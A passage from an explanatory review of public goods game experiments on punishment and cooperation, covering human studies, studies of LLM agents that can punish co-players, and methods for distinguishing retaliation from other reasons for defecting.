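Normalising efficiency also produces some of the variation. In a group of four with a multiplier of 1.1, full cooperation adds only 8 tokens per round, so one player who spends 1 token to remove 3 from another destroys half the possible gain. With a multiplier of 2.8, full cooperation adds 144 tokens, and the same punishment destroys less than 3% of the gain. A large loss in normalised efficiency may therefore mean that people punished heavily, or only that cooperation could add little in that game.

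### Predicting the effect in new games

If the differences between settings follow a pattern, a model trained on some games should be able to predict the results of others. Alsobay and colleagues trained several statistical models on the 150 complete pairs from the first wave. The models predicted efficiency with punishment from the features of a game and the group's efficiency without punishment. Efficiency here is ordinary efficiency, which is actual earnings divided by earnings under full cooperation.

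The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks unhelpful coefficients towards zero. It also included the products of pairs of features, so the effect of one could depend on another. On the 20 new settings, its typical error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for a constant guess based on the first wave's average. This is a 53% reduction in squared error.

Alsobay and colleagues gave the same task and information to 53 academics and 500 laypeople. The academics' average forecast improved on the constant guess by 2%, and the laypeople's by 5%. None of the 553 individuals beat the model.

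This is good evidence that intuition is a poor guide to how the features combine. However, the best layperson scored almost the same as the model. Only six of the academics were recruited because they had written papers on public goods games, and the academics spent a median of 29 seconds on each forecast. With only 20 settings, the 95% confidence interval for the model's lead over the academics' average forecast narrowly includes zero.

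### Which features mattered

Alsobay and colleagues measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the 20 new settings and recording how much the model's error grew. Shuffling the values for chat increased the error by 60%. The next most important features were, in order, whether the endowment started in the pot (18%), all-or-nothing contributions, the number of rounds (11.5%), the visibility of earnings and the availability of rewards (4.6%).

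Groups with punishment did better if they could chat, whatever the other features of the game were. Players can use chat to agree on what counts as free riding and who will punish it. This could keep them from jointly punishing a free rider more than any of them intended. Being able to give rewards also helped consistently, but less than chat did.

The effects of the other features depended on the rest of the design. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk, and this effect was smaller when they could also see one another's earnings. Perhaps groups that talk can establish a norm early and then rarely need to enforce it. Visible earnings might weaken the effect by showing players that those who don't punish earn more. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

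The effect of punishment also depended on where the tokens started, even though leaving them in the pot and moving them there have the same financial consequences. Starting them in the pot (the opt-out version) made punishment work better when players could choose any amount, but worse when they had to choose all or nothing. Visible earnings weakened the positive effect and strengthened the negative one. Simplifying the game to two moves, as many experimenters do with LLM agents, may therefore change how well punishment works as well as make the record easier to read.

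The ratio between what punishment costs the punisher and what it takes from the punished player had almost no predictive value, although it determines how many players are needed to deter a free rider. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the context of punishment may matter more than its strength, or that their model may have fit chance patterns in the training data. It's also possible that two effects cancel out, since stronger punishment deters more free riding but destroys more earnings each time someone uses it.

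The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the models agreed only that chat was the most important feature and ordered the others differently. Even chat's lead is hard to interpret. The elastic net predicted earnings with punishment, and the first wave usually had only one group per setting without punishment, which gives a noisy measure of how well the setting worked without it. If chat raises cooperation in general, it would help the model predict earnings even if it did not make punishment more effective.

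### What follows for a test with one design

A researcher who tests a single design learns only about that design. Suppose punishment lowers earnings in groups of four that play ten rounds without chat. That result may be correct, but punishment could still raise earnings in a longer game with chat. Testing more groups would make the estimate for the original design more precise, but would not show whether it applies to other designs.

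Results also depend on the design in other fields. *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) randomly assigned participants to 45 designs for testing the same question, and the results varied far more than would be expected by chance. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) collects 11 comparisons of this kind, in which the true effect varied between designs by 0.14 to 0.78, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. If an effect averages 0.3 in these units and its standard deviation between designs is also 0.3, about one design in six will show an effect in the opposite direction.

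With a limited budget, it makes sense to spread the groups over several designs, varying chat, game length and the form of the contribution first. Tests of LLM agents also need to cover different models and prompts. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran a public goods game in 268 configurations and found that moving a sentence within the prompt could change that sentence's effect. Results from people may not carry over to LLM agents. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), punishment lowered contributions in four of nine language models.

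Even when researchers sample many designs, they have to choose which dimensions to vary, and they won't see the effect of any feature they leave out. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024) also object that the method cannot guarantee that results hold outside the laboratory. They prefer representative design, introduced by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which researchers sample situations from the environment they want to understand. Almaatouq accepts part of this point in the MIT Sloan statement. He describes a large gap between these games and matters such as vaccination, and advises policymakers to run an experiment in their own setting.

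Nearly all the participants also came from one online platform, where Alsobay and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Herrmann and colleagues found differences between cities, which suggests that the same 360 conditions could produce a different pattern elsewhere. Each person played only one game, of at most 30 rounds, so the data don't show what experienced players would do or whether punishment raises earnings over 50 rounds.

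Alsobay and colleagues analysed contributions and earnings, not the strategies of individual players. A group in which everyone retaliates and a group in which one member does all the punishing could have the same efficiency.

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) returned to the individual records and had a language model rate first-wave participants on up to 30 traits. A second model used these profiles to simulate 250 games from the second wave. The researchers scored the simulations on a scale where 0 is the result of an uninformed guess and 100 is the match between two samples of people. The simulations scored −1 without a profile and 65.5 with a profile of one trait: how sharply a person cut their contributions after others had free ridden or otherwise behaved badly.

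This fits the idea that withholding cooperation affects how well a group does. But each profile also quoted evidence from the person's record, which could include their actual contributions, and those numbers may have helped as much as the trait did. Which traits were most useful also changed when Na and colleagues switched to other language models.

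## AI agents that are given the chance to punish

Most of the LLM agents described so far could respond to a free rider only by withholding cooperation. Several experimenters have also let agents pay to reduce another player's earnings, usually 1 token for every 3 removed. The experimenters can then measure how often agents punish, whom they punish, and whether the group gains from it. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the results may not hold for current agents.

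### Rewards and punishments in the same game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In every round, each agent joined one of the two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one.

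If all seven agents joined the same group, a free rider saved 20 tokens and lost 4.6 from its own share of the pot, a net gain of 15.4. The other six could more than cancel that gain by spending one token each, which took 18 tokens from the free rider. Rewards only moved tokens from one agent to another, so two agents couldn't both profit by rewarding each other, whereas people in Rand and colleagues' experiment could.

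The table compares the models with the human participants. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (by the end) | 1.66 | Not reported |
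| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The four models without extended reasoning moved towards high contributions. o1-mini left the group that had sanctions and eventually contributed nothing. o3-mini at the low and medium settings kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting switched back and forth between cooperation and defection.

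The paper concludes that reasoning models struggle to cooperate and often become free riders. The evidence for o1-mini is fairly good because it comes from five runs. But o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting had only one run each, so the evidence for the fourth pattern comes from just two games. At the medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and always contributed more than 5 tokens. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, but the company's training in general can't be the whole explanation, because its GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini models never free rode.

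Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. The models may still be willing to punish. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o played only with copies of themselves, and none of the copies free rode, so there was little to punish. To measure their willingness, an experimenter would have to put a free rider in the group.

It is also unclear whether the threat of punishment kept contributions high. Llama 3.3 usually contributed 94% of its tokens. In single runs with different punishment terms, it contributed 94% when spending one token removed only one from the target, and 92% when spending three removed three. In a published rationale, Llama 3.3 wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and, by extension, its own, and that it hoped to influence how others assigned rewards and punishments. But a player in a group of seven who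 contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6 from that contribution, so some of this cooperation may come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

### How often agents punish

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested three models from 2024 in a donor game. Twelve copies of the same model played together, each starting with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, donors decided how many units to give, and their recipients received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see what their recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

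After the last round, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the survivors for the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes ran five sets of ten generations for each model. They then repeated the experiment, letting agents spend any number of units to remove twice as many from the recipient.

Gemini 1.5 Flash agents used costly punishment in 14.29% of encounters and ended up with far fewer units than when they couldn't punish. GPT-4o agents used it in 1.65%, and their results changed little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents used it in only 0.06%, yet their average final resources rose. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude was able to use costly punishment to achieve higher scores.

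The data don't fully support that conclusion. The experiment had 3,600 encounters (six pairs, 12 rounds, ten generations and five runs), or 7,200 counting both of the games that each generation played, so a punishment rate of 0.06% means about two to four punishments in total. The possibility of punishment may have deterred Claude's agents, since the prompt warned them that others might punish them too. But the gain could also be luck. Without the option to punish, Claude's agents developed cooperation in only three of five runs, so one or two more successful runs would have raised the average considerably.

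Agents punished much more in *PGG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark described on Ecosyste.ms. It placed 18 models in groups of five for ten rounds, and each model played 113 to 148 games. Players started with 20 tokens, received no further allotment, and kept their earnings from round to round. In each round they sent public messages and could contribute any part of their balance, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. They could then spend up to 10 tokens to punish one other player, who lost three times the amount spent, up to a cap.

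Gemini 2.0 Flash spent the largest share of its tokens on punishment, an average of 20%, while several other models spent about 1%. GPT-4.5 Preview and two Claude Sonnet models were especially likely to punish a player who had punished them in the previous round. The published messages include threats against free riders, but also calls to punish whoever was in the lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet told another player that it had punished them for contributing too much.

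The prompt set agents the goal of maximising their tokens relative to the other players, which helps explain these attacks. An agent that spends 1 token on punishment gains 2 relative to the target and loses 1 relative to each of the other three players, so attacking a close rival can improve its rank even if the rival has contributed generously. Contributing never improves rank directly, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and only the contributor gives up tokens. Punishment in this game is therefore weak evidence that an agent objects to free riding.

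Under the same goal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished with the highest average of any model, 237 tokens, but ranked only 13th because its partners also did well. The top-ranked model, o1, averaged 154. Each player would have finished with about 2,200 tokens if everyone had always contributed everything and nobody had punished.

In a version of *PGG-Bench* without messages, the rate of punishment more than doubled. Contributions started at 37% of players' balances and fell to 25% by round 9. The models' median final balances were between 4 and 12 tokens, less than they had at the start. Rates of retaliation hardly changed, so retaliation probably didn't cause the increase in punishment.

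### Whether the group gains

Messages had a different effect in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). Each group consisted of four models from 2024: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The agents played the standard game with 20 new tokens per round, a multiplier of 1.6 and punishment that removed 3 tokens for every 1 spent. They knew there would be ten rounds, and their prompt gave maximising their own score as their sole objective. The main conditions had 30 trials each.

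When each agent could send one word before contributing, the contribution rate rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Players would have earned 200 tokens each if nobody had contributed or punished. Since contributions can only raise a group's total earnings, punishment must have reduced average earnings by at least 15.6 tokens without messages and 72.5 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment, but they don't report how often agents punished each kind of player.

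Some of Madmoun and Lahlou's figures don't fit the game's rules. With a multiplier of 4, players who contribute everything for ten rounds should earn 800 tokens each, but the paper reports 480 alongside a contribution rate of 100%. The contribution rate may therefore measure something other than the share of tokens that players contributed. All the main conditions included the punishment stage, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have contributed less without it.

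The reasons agents gave in the game suggest that some of them punished small differences in contributions. A DeepSeek agent wanted to punish a player who had contributed 10 tokens when others had contributed 12 to 15. A Qwen agent stopped contributing in the last round, partly because others had punished it heavily even though it had given about as much as the group average. When agents punish this much, even a group that cooperates fairly well can do worse than a group of free riders.

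The newest of these experiments let only one player punish. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five play 20 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. One agent was the manager, who saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three from the punished player or gave three to the rewarded one. They ran five trials per condition in June 2026, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

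Groups of Grok agents contributed in 16% of decisions when they had neither a manager nor messages, and in 100% when they had a manager. Groups of Qwen agents went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how they chose their manager. Seyedin and colleagues interpret these increases as enforcement turning defectors into cooperators.

But the groups with a manager could also send messages. In separate runs without a manager, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. So enforcement can account for only about 5 percentage points of Grok's improvement, and possibly none of Qwen's.

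Groups that combined different models provide a better comparison because they could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of decisions. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five combinations that included Qwen, but only 0.5 points lower in the one that didn't. This is reasonable evidence that having a manager helped, although managers could reward as well as punish. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so these percentages don't measure how much agents contributed. Without a manager or messages, Claude contributed in 100% of decisions but gave only half its tokens on average.

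In another experiment, the agents did not choose whether to be punishers. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, used the diner's dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill choose between a cheap meal and an expensive one. Two groups of four Llama 3 70B agents from 2024 played ten rounds. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies:

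- An easy-going cooperator always orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist also punishes agents who fail to punish.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and cooperates from then on.

After each round, a formula determined whether an agent adopted the strategy of a randomly chosen agent. The chance of switching was 73% if the other agent's payoff was 1 point higher and 95% if it was 3 points higher. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested two starting mixes of strategies under three punishment rules, running each combination once. When the prompt let the model decide the cost of punishment, reluctant cooperators took over. When punishment took three or six times as many points from the target as from the punisher, reluctant cooperators declined in both mixes while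 moralists and cooperator-punishers increased.

The agents always ordered the meal that their strategy required, so the experiment shows that the model can follow a written rule about punishment, but not that it is inclined to punish. The formula also produced much of the result, since stronger punishment lowered defectors' payoffs and made other agents less likely to copy them. With eight agents and one run per condition, chance could easily have decided which of two similar strategies survived.

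### Whom agents punish

The punishment condition in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* provides the most detailed evidence on whom agents punish. Teo gave the 2024 Qwen 2.5 models the same ten-round game as before, but added a punishment stage. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign up to 10 points to every other player, spending 1 token per point to remove 3 from that player. Teo used 24 groups of four to match Herrmann and colleagues' human sample.

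The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models with neutral instructions. The slope is the extra punishment a player received for each additional token it contributed, so a positive slope means higher contributors received more punishment. The last column shows how closely the punishment an agent received in one round was related to the punishment it gave in the next.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, with punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Correlation between punishment received and given |
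|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any size. In the last round, contributions were 0.3 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without it. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, they were about 12 tokens higher with punishment.

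This may be because the agents didn't know, when deciding how much to contribute, that others could punish them. Teo states that the paper reproduces every prompt that the agents received, and none of the contribution prompts mentions a punishment stage. If so, the experiment measured how agents use punishment but couldn't measure deterrence.

Higher contributors were punished more at three of the six model sizes. The slope of 0.62 means that a player who contributed 10 tokens more than another received about six more units of punishment. At 32 billion parameters, low contributors were punished more. There was no steady trend with size, so the results don't support a general claim that small models punish cooperators and large ones punish free riders.

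When people punish high contributors, a common explanation is revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge can't explain the strong positive slopes in round 1 at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, because nobody has been punished before the first punishment stage. Those slopes also can't be a response to defections in earlier rounds. At 7 billion parameters, however, low contributors drew more punishment in round 1, while high contributors drew more over the whole game. This model therefore doesn't fit Teo's description of antisocial targeting as a reflex that is already present at the start.

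The agents could still have been reacting to the current round's contributions, which they had seen. Some may have punished players for standing out. Others may have mistaken the points for a kind of credit and given them to high contributors. A small model might also copy the contribution figures, because the prompt lists them just before it asks for a number for each player. The round-1 slopes are compatible with all of these explanations.

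The correlations between punishment received and punishment given ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, which Teo takes as a sign that the agents did not retaliate. But the printed punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier rounds or any punishment the agent has received. Agents couldn't retaliate for punishment they didn't know about, so the low correlations are very little evidence of whether these models would retaliate if they had that information.

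Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" affected the agents. Four versions of the prompt referred to the penalty as a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment". The amount an agent gave up to impose it and its effect stayed the same. The table shows average contributions in the last round.

| Model size (billion parameters) | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
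| 1.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The word "punishment" produced the highest contributions at three model sizes and the lowest only at 7 billion parameters, so the harsher word did not consistently discourage cooperation. The results for "deduction" are identical to those in the main comparison, so the main runs apparently used that milder word.

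Teo concludes that contributions fell because of the penalty's economic cost, not the connotations of its name. The test supports the claim about the name better than the claim about the cost, because all four versions had the same cost and comparing them can't show what effect it had. The choice of word also made a difference of up to 4.8 tokens, more than twice the largest difference between the games with and without punishment. The wording may therefore matter for reasons other than how harsh it sounds, or the results may vary a lot from one set of games to another.

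Teo treats the targeting of high contributors as a secondary finding that needs replication, because the slopes changed direction between model sizes and changed substantially with the wording. He also notes that the program that read the agents' answers recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so the total amount of punishment is a lower bound. His argument that this hardly affects the slopes and correlations seems too optimistic. If the program had missed half of the answers at random, the slopes would be about half their true size, and the correlations would also be closer to zero.

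### Differences between models and between designs

These experiments disagree about almost everything, but they also differ in almost every part of their design.

| Experiment | Groups | Goal in the prompt | Comparison without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Copies of one model | None | None, since agents chose their own group |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Copies of one model | Most units at the end | Yes |
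| *PGG-Bench* | Different models | Most tokens relative to others | None |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Four different models | Highest personal score | None in the main conditions |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Copies or different models | Highest own earnings | Matched for mixed groups only |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Copies with assigned strategies | Follow the strategy | None |
| Teo | Copies of one model | None | Yes |

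Differences between models are clearest within a single experiment, where every model faced the same rules. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished more than 200 times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the donor game, and Gemini 2.0 Flash spent about 20 times as much on punishment as the models that spent the least in *PGG-Bench*. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. Some tendencies do appear in more than one design. For example, Llama 3.3 70B punished little both in groups of its own copies and among other models.

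The game's design can also change how the same model behaves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never punished in the donor game, but in *PGG-Bench* it threatened and punished other players and announced revenge. In the donor game, it never met a partner again and its goal was to collect units. In *PGG-Bench*, it faced the same four players for ten rounds, could send messages and had to finish ahead of them. Any of these differences could explain the change in behavior, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

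The goal also affects what counts as success. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini at its medium setting contributed little more than half its tokens, and they classify it as rigid and suboptimal. At the same setting, it came third of 18 in *PGG-Bench*, where holding back tokens helps a player finish ahead.

How much agents punish may also depend on what else they can do. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 strongly preferred rewarding to punishing when they could do either. Madmoun and Lahlou studied groups that included both models but had no way to give rewards, and agents punished so heavily that earnings fell below the level of universal free riding. Perhaps agents turn to punishment when it is the only way to influence others. Or Mixtral and Qwen may have done most of the punishing, and a breakdown by model would show whether they did.

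Only two of the experiments compare whole games with and without a punishment option while keeping the other rules the same. In the donor game, the option led to a small gain for one model, a large loss for another, and little change for a third. In the other experiment, all six sizes of Qwen 2.5 contributed slightly less when punishment was available. This fits the benchmark of nine models in the previous section, in which punishment lowered contributions for four. So there is no good evidence yet that a punishment stage reliably helps LLM agents cooperate, as it helps people in many cities. But it is too early to conclude that punishment can't help, because there are so few matched comparisons and the agents in one of them may not have known about the threat.

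Familiarity with the game may also influence how agents behave. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, point out that models may have learned strategies for standard games from their training data. In their simulation, agents harvest a shared resource and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, but the prompt doesn't explain the payoffs. The agents have to learn the effects of harvesting and punishing from experience, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook strategy. But an agent may also punish without knowing how much it will lose, so the punishment is weaker evidence that it is willing to accept that loss.

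Agents can also respond to rule-breaking outside games with fixed moves. In an open-ended study with 100 agents that Google DeepMind published in 2026, some agents objected when others broke the rules. Their objections suggest that they recognised the violations and would comment on them without being told to punish anyone. But they had no power to impose penalties, so the study can't show whether they would have given up anything of their own to punish the offenders.

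## Telling retaliation apart from other behaviour

As the first section showed, a test needs a defection, because always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce identical moves until someone defects. Rossetti and Hilbe point out that random errors help, because they reveal how a player responds when a partner defects by mistake. Experimenters can also plant a defection themselves. But even when a player clearly defects because someone else did, the reason may not be punishment.

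### One defection in round 4

Suppose an agent plays an all-or-nothing public goods game with three scripted co-players. The co-players cooperate in every round except round 4, when one, two or all three of them defect. The table shows the agent's moves in rounds 5, 6 and 7 under seven rules. The threshold is the number of co-players who must defect in the same round before the agent responds.

| Rule | One defects in round 4 | Two defect | All three defect |
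|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C | C C C | C C C |
| Tit-for-tat, threshold 1 | D C C | D C C | D C C |
| Tit-for-tat, threshold 2 | C C C | D C C | D C C |
| Tit-for-tat, threshold 3 | C C C | C C C | D C C |
| Grim trigger, threshold 1 | D D D | D D D | D D D |
| Grim trigger, threshold 2 | C C C | D D D | D D D |
| Grim trigger, threshold 3 | C C C | C C C | D D D |

With a single defector, five of the seven rules produce the same three moves. The three versions together distinguish all seven rules, but each version needs a new game, because a grim trigger player that saw a defection in the first version would keep defecting in the others.

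The co-players need a script because real players would react to the agent. Suppose four real players follow tit-for-tat with a threshold of 1, and one of them defects by mistake in round 4. In round 5 the other three defect, while the player who made the mistake cooperates because it has seen only cooperation from the others. Every player has now seen a defection in round 5, so all four defect from round 6 until the end of the game. Four grim trigger players would make the same moves.

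The script also makes defection harder to interpret from round 6 onward. An agent that defected in round 5 and met no response has learned that it can defect without consequences. If it defects again, it may still be retaliating, or it may be exploiting players who seem to tolerate defection. Defection in round 5 is therefore the clearest evidence of retaliation.

### Other reasons to defect after a defection

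At least five other explanations could account for a defection in round 5.

| Explanation | Why the agent defects | How to separate it from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It defects now and then, whatever happens | Run the same game without the planted defection |
| Approaching end | It had planned to stop cooperating around then | Run the same game without the planted defection, and plant it in different rounds |
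| Imitation | It copies what it has just seen | Show it a defection in another group that cost it nothing |
| Self-protection | It expects more defections and sees no point in contributing | Force the defector to contribute from round 5 on, and tell the agent |
| Dislike of unequal payoffs | The defector is ahead, and the agent wants to catch up | Give a co-player the same lead through a random bonus |

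The most important comparison is with the same game without a planted defection. If the agent defects in round 5 in 60% of games with the planted defection and 15% of games without it, the planted defection raises the rate by 45 percentage points. Noise and the approaching end of the game can't explain that difference, because they affect both versions equally. The other three explanations remain possible, because they involve real responses to the defection.

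A costly punishment stage helps distinguish retaliation from imitation, self-protection and exploitation. If the defector only withheld a contribution, an imitator has no act of punishment to copy. An agent that is only protecting itself has no reason to give up some of its payoff to punish a defector once that defector has to contribute anyway. Without a punishment stage, an agent that withholds its own contribution may be exploiting a player who can't respond, so the results of the same design are harder to interpret.

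Varying the price of punishment can separate a wish to punish from a dislike of unequal payoffs. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a lone free rider finishes the round 20 tokens ahead of each contributor. If each token a contributor spends on punishment takes three from the free rider, spending one token narrows the gap between them by two. If it takes only one, the gap doesn't change, so an agent that still punishes isn't trying to catch up with the free rider.

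### Punishment with nothing to gain

A player who punishes in the middle of a game may be doing so to earn more in later rounds. In the earlier example, a contributor spends 4 tokens to punish a free rider, and earns 8 more tokens in every later round if the free rider starts contributing. In round 6 of a ten-round game, four rounds remain, so the possible gain is 32 tokens, and a selfish player would punish if the chance of success were above 1 in 8. In round 9 the chance would have to be above 1 in 2. In round 10 a selfish player would not punish, because there are no later rounds in which to recover the 4 tokens.

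Researchers call punishment strategic if the punisher expects to profit from it later. Strategic punishment should become less common as a known end approaches and disappear in the last round. It should also disappear among strangers who will never meet again, provided that nobody else can see who punished. A player who still pays to punish under these conditions must have some other motive, such as anger or a sense of fairness, or must be following a habit from longer relationships. Punishment in the middle of a game could have any of these causes or could be strategic.

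The argument assumes that the player knows it is the last round and understands what the payment does. Researchers also need to check that players punish free riders more than contributors, since a confused player might punish at random.

Withholding cooperation in the last round doesn't show that a player is retaliating, because a selfish player would defect against everyone in that round. The last round can still be used to test for rewards, because a player who cooperates then, but only with partners who have cooperated, gives up earnings to treat them well.

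*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open language models this way. Each model played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with strangers and saw a score summarising each stranger's past moves. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the difference was 37 points. Defection always earns more in a single round, so refusing to cooperate with a low scorer is no evidence of punishment. Cooperating with high scorers is more informative because it lowers the model's own payoff.

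In half the trials, the prompt added that future opponents would see the model's move. This raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 among the others. Concern for reputation seems to explain some of the cooperation, but much less than the stranger's score does.

### Cooperation rates after each outcome

Researchers have four main ways to work out which strategy a player follows. The simplest is to count how often the player cooperates after each outcome of the previous round:

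cooperation rate after outcome s = (times the player cooperated right after s) / (times s occurred)

In a two-player game, s can be CC, CD, DC or DD, with the player's own move first. All the experiments with language models in the rest of this section have two players, except one on a network. Their results don't show how many defectors a model would tolerate in a group.

Jung and colleagues use the difference between two of these rates as a measure of retaliation:

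cooperation drop = rate after CC − rate after CD

They also compare how much a model cooperates overall with generous partners and with extortionate ones. Generous partners always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and extortionate partners follow a rule designed to earn more than the model does. Each game had 30 rounds, and the models played 50 games in each of four settings.

| Model | Type | Cooperation drop | Cooperation with generous minus extortionate partners |
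|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | Reasoning | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Reasoning | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | Instruction-tuned | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Instruction-tuned | −0.28 | −0.12 |

Qwen's drop of 0.93 is strong evidence that it responds to defection. It doesn't show whether Qwen forgives, because a tit-for-tat player and a grim trigger player would both score 1. Jung and colleagues say instruction-tuned models often show "passive compliance", but this doesn't fit Llama well. A player who always cooperates would score 0, while Llama's score was negative because it defected more often after mutual cooperation than after being exploited.

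Jung and colleagues study a "society" of five agents that meet in pairs for ten rounds at a time. They also record the first round in which each agent defects, or round 11 if it never does. An early first defection could mean that the agent anticipates the end, but it could also be noise. An agent that defects at random in 10% of rounds has a 65% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their models often switched back and forth, which makes this measure harder to interpret for models than for people.

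Pooling data from different players can make cooperation appear to drop after a defection even when no player reacts to the others. Suppose one model cooperates at random in 90% of rounds and another in 10%, and each plays only against its own copy. In the combined data, cooperation is 89% after CC and 50% after CD, a drop of 0.39, because most cases of mutual cooperation come from the more cooperative model. Many experiments with LLM agents use groups of copies, so researchers should calculate these rates separately for each model.

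In larger groups, researchers can calculate how often players cooperate for each share of cooperators among the other players. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* does this for a human experiment and a simulation on the same networks. In one network, each of 625 players had four neighbours and chose a single move to play against all of them. Cooperation among the LLM agents fell early and then stabilised, as it had among people. But the researchers had selected Llama 4 from nine models because its cooperation rate was closest to the human one, so some of this agreement results from that selection.

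The individual results were much less similar. People cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The LLM agents cooperated in 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. When the agents had cooperated in the previous round, their cooperation rates typically differed from the human rates by about 40 points for the same share of cooperating neighbours. When they had defected, the relationship between their neighbours' cooperation and their own was the reverse of the human one.

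Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who moved at random reduced the 40-point error to about 26 points. In a second network, where the number of neighbours varied, simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability matched the spread of human cooperation rates better than the LLM agents did. A realistic group average is therefore poor evidence that individuals retaliate as people do.

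### Fitting a list of known strategies

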